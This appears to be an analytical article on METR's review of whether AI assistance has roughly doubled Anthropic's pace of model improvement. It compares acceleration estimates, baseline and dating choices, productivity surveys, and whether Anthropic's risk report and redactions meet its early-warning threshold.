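METR started from the view that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to have diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of compute. Doubling the pace would therefore probably require a large increase in some other input. The team still disagrees internally, according to METR's text, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. But most of those who worked on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving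 its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised by a true speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times, and they limit the conclusion to well-specified tasks.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI. The company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

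The conclusion about a doubling also rests on interviews, internal data and METR's judgement. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore wider than the statistical interval, which covers only the uncertainty in fitting the index.

### How the models and dates change the result

Anthropic had published several estimates before METR's. The table compares them with METR's results under different choices.

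| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026, pace changes at Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9x |
| Anthropic, April 2026, pace changes at Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3x |
| Anthropic, system card for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5x |
| Anthropic, system card for Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7x |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9x |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR, range across other choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |

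In the April figures, the size of the speedup depends heavily on where the analyst puts the bend. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, which scored far above its earlier models. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a bend at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a bend at Opus 4.6. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so in the second case one unusually strong model determined almost the whole slope after the bend. Taken literally, that 4.3-fold increase was close to OpenAI's fivefold threshold.

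In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd was sceptical of such readings because Mythos Preview was a single data point and an unusually large training run. He also thought AI assistance had probably not sped up research enough to explain the jump. Three more models have since strengthened the case for a faster pace. The Indian Express reports that METR's data include the unreleased Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and the other two between August and October.

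According to Infobae, METR says its 1.9x estimate is higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 system card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the underlying pace had not changed. He never found that argument convincing, but he accepts that it was valid until the internal results came out.

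A rough check with public scores also gives a smaller speed-up. Opus 4.5 scored about 150 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, and Fable 5 scored between 161 and 162.5, depending on the edition, by June 2026. That is 19 to 21 points a year, or 1.2 to 1.4 times the earlier trend of 15.5. The scores come from different editions of the index, and Opus 4.5 was below the record when it came out, so this is weak evidence of any acceleration. The comparison does suggest that much of METR's result depends on models the public can't test.

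Including unreleased models is right for a study of how fast a company's research is moving, but the study needs to date every model the same way. Suppose a company always releases a model two months after it finishes training. If an analyst dates old models by release and the newest one by the end of training, 12 months of progress will appear to have taken ten. That alone produces an acceleration factor of 1.2, and it would turn a true factor of 1.6 into 1.9.

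### A fast year or a slow baseline?

An acceleration factor also rises if the earlier period was unusually slow. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's early growth was abnormally low as a possible source of error. To see how much this could matter, take a current pace of 29 points a year, close to Anthropic's April estimate:

| Earlier rate | Acceleration factor |
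|---|---|
| 8.3 points a year (Epoch AI's frontier before April 2024) | 3.5x |
| 15.5 points a year (Epoch AI's frontier after April 2024) | 1.9x |
| 20 points a year (a hypothetical faster baseline) | 1.4x |

METR obtained 1.4x when it included models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers possible. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the second case, the competitors' scores exaggerate their progress, and Anthropic's series is the better guide to its progress. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right, so the published evidence is consistent with anything from a modest speed-up to a doubling.

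The table also shows that the field's pace had already nearly doubled once, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a hyperbolic curve, and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. A curve flexible enough to follow noise does worse on this kind of test. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

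That speed-up came from a new training method, at a time when AI could do little AI research by itself. If a company's pace doubles, the cause may therefore be another good method or AI doing more of the research, and the size of the increase doesn't show which.

OpenAI's pace from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra shows no second acceleration. Either Anthropic pulled away from its main rival over the past year, or OpenAI's unreleased models have also improved faster than its public ones. METR hasn't published a comparable study of OpenAI, so it isn't clear which.

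### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and everything else alone to about 1.2 times.

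The calculation is rough because METR's 80 percent refers to October 2026, while the 1.9x is an average for the year since October 2025. The current pace could be above or below that average. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began. If so, AI's share of the year's extra progress was smaller than 80 percent.

Staff surveys point in the same direction but are hard to use. In February, the median Anthropic researcher reported being twice as productive with Opus 4.6. Todd gives an average of four times for Mythos Preview in the spring. By October, according to The Indian Express, users of the strongest internal model reported about 12 times, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The reported gains rose sixfold in eight months, but Anthropic's benchmark progress did not speed up nearly as much. METR called the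 latest figures very weak evidence because they came from quick Slack polls and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

Code is easier to count than productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In one simple economic model,

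growth in research output = (growth in code)^s

where s is the share of coding in the job and the amount of other work stays the same. If coding was a third of the job, eight times as much code doubles the output. If it was half, output rises 2.8-fold.

Kwa says all the models he tried gave more than a doubling, but he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half the new code were padding, the increase in useful code would be fourfold, and the same formula would give 1.6x and 2x. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion, says others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

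Progress also speeds up by less than research output rises. If the pace rises with the square root of output, AI would have to make researchers 2.9 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7-fold. That is above Kwa's minimum of 2 and far below the 12 times that staff reported, so METR's attribution is at least plausible. But the square root is only an illustration, and a weaker link between labour and progress would require a much larger gain in productivity.

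Anthropic's researchers told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, and METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The researchers also described early signs that it might soon do so. METR saw no serious shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The pace could rise further if AI takes over more of the research, or slow if METR missed a bottleneck. Extrapolating from the 1.9x figure would miss either change.

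A company could test directly whether AI caused the speedup by randomly assigning some of a set of comparable projects to teams limited to an older model. The difference in speed would separate the effect of AI from that of better ideas or more experienced staff. The trial would also slow those teams down, which may be why no company has published one on frontier research.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

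Cotra thinks progress has sped up. The threshold compares the current pace with the fastest sustained earlier rate, and a doubling that looks likely but hasn't happened yet also counts.

On the measured pace alone, the test is about as likely to be met as not. METR's estimate of 1.9x is slightly below 2x, and its interval extends well to either side. Comparing against the fastest earlier rate makes the test harder to meet, particularly if Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was unusually slow. The wording about future progress makes it easier, because the pace was still rising on some of METR's measures and METR found no clear obstacle ahead. Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, but it depends more on the wording about future progress than on the 1.9x estimate.

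In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little danger of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion.

The public version of the next risk report, in August, said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

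NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These two findings are compatible because the threshold, a doubled pace of progress, is meant to prompt preparation before the danger is high.

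The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A company that has to act only when its best estimate passes 2 can postpone action by choosing a slightly faster baseline or leaving out its newest model. A better rule would specify what the company must do when the range of plausible values includes the threshold. If the 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 system card had the same relative uncertainty as METR's estimate, its interval would have reached 2.5, so such a rule would already have applied.

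METR's access only partly solved the problem of self-certification. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, but could not publish it. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

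His second reason is serious, since publishing an explanation of the speed-up might help competitors achieve it too, but it doesn't apply equally to everything METR saw. A plot of index scores over time would help a competitor much less than a description of a new training method, and it would let outsiders recalculate the acceleration with a different baseline. Regulators or other auditors could also read the full report in private. A second independent reading would be useful because METR says that even people with access to the evidence disagree about how to interpret it.

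In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy.
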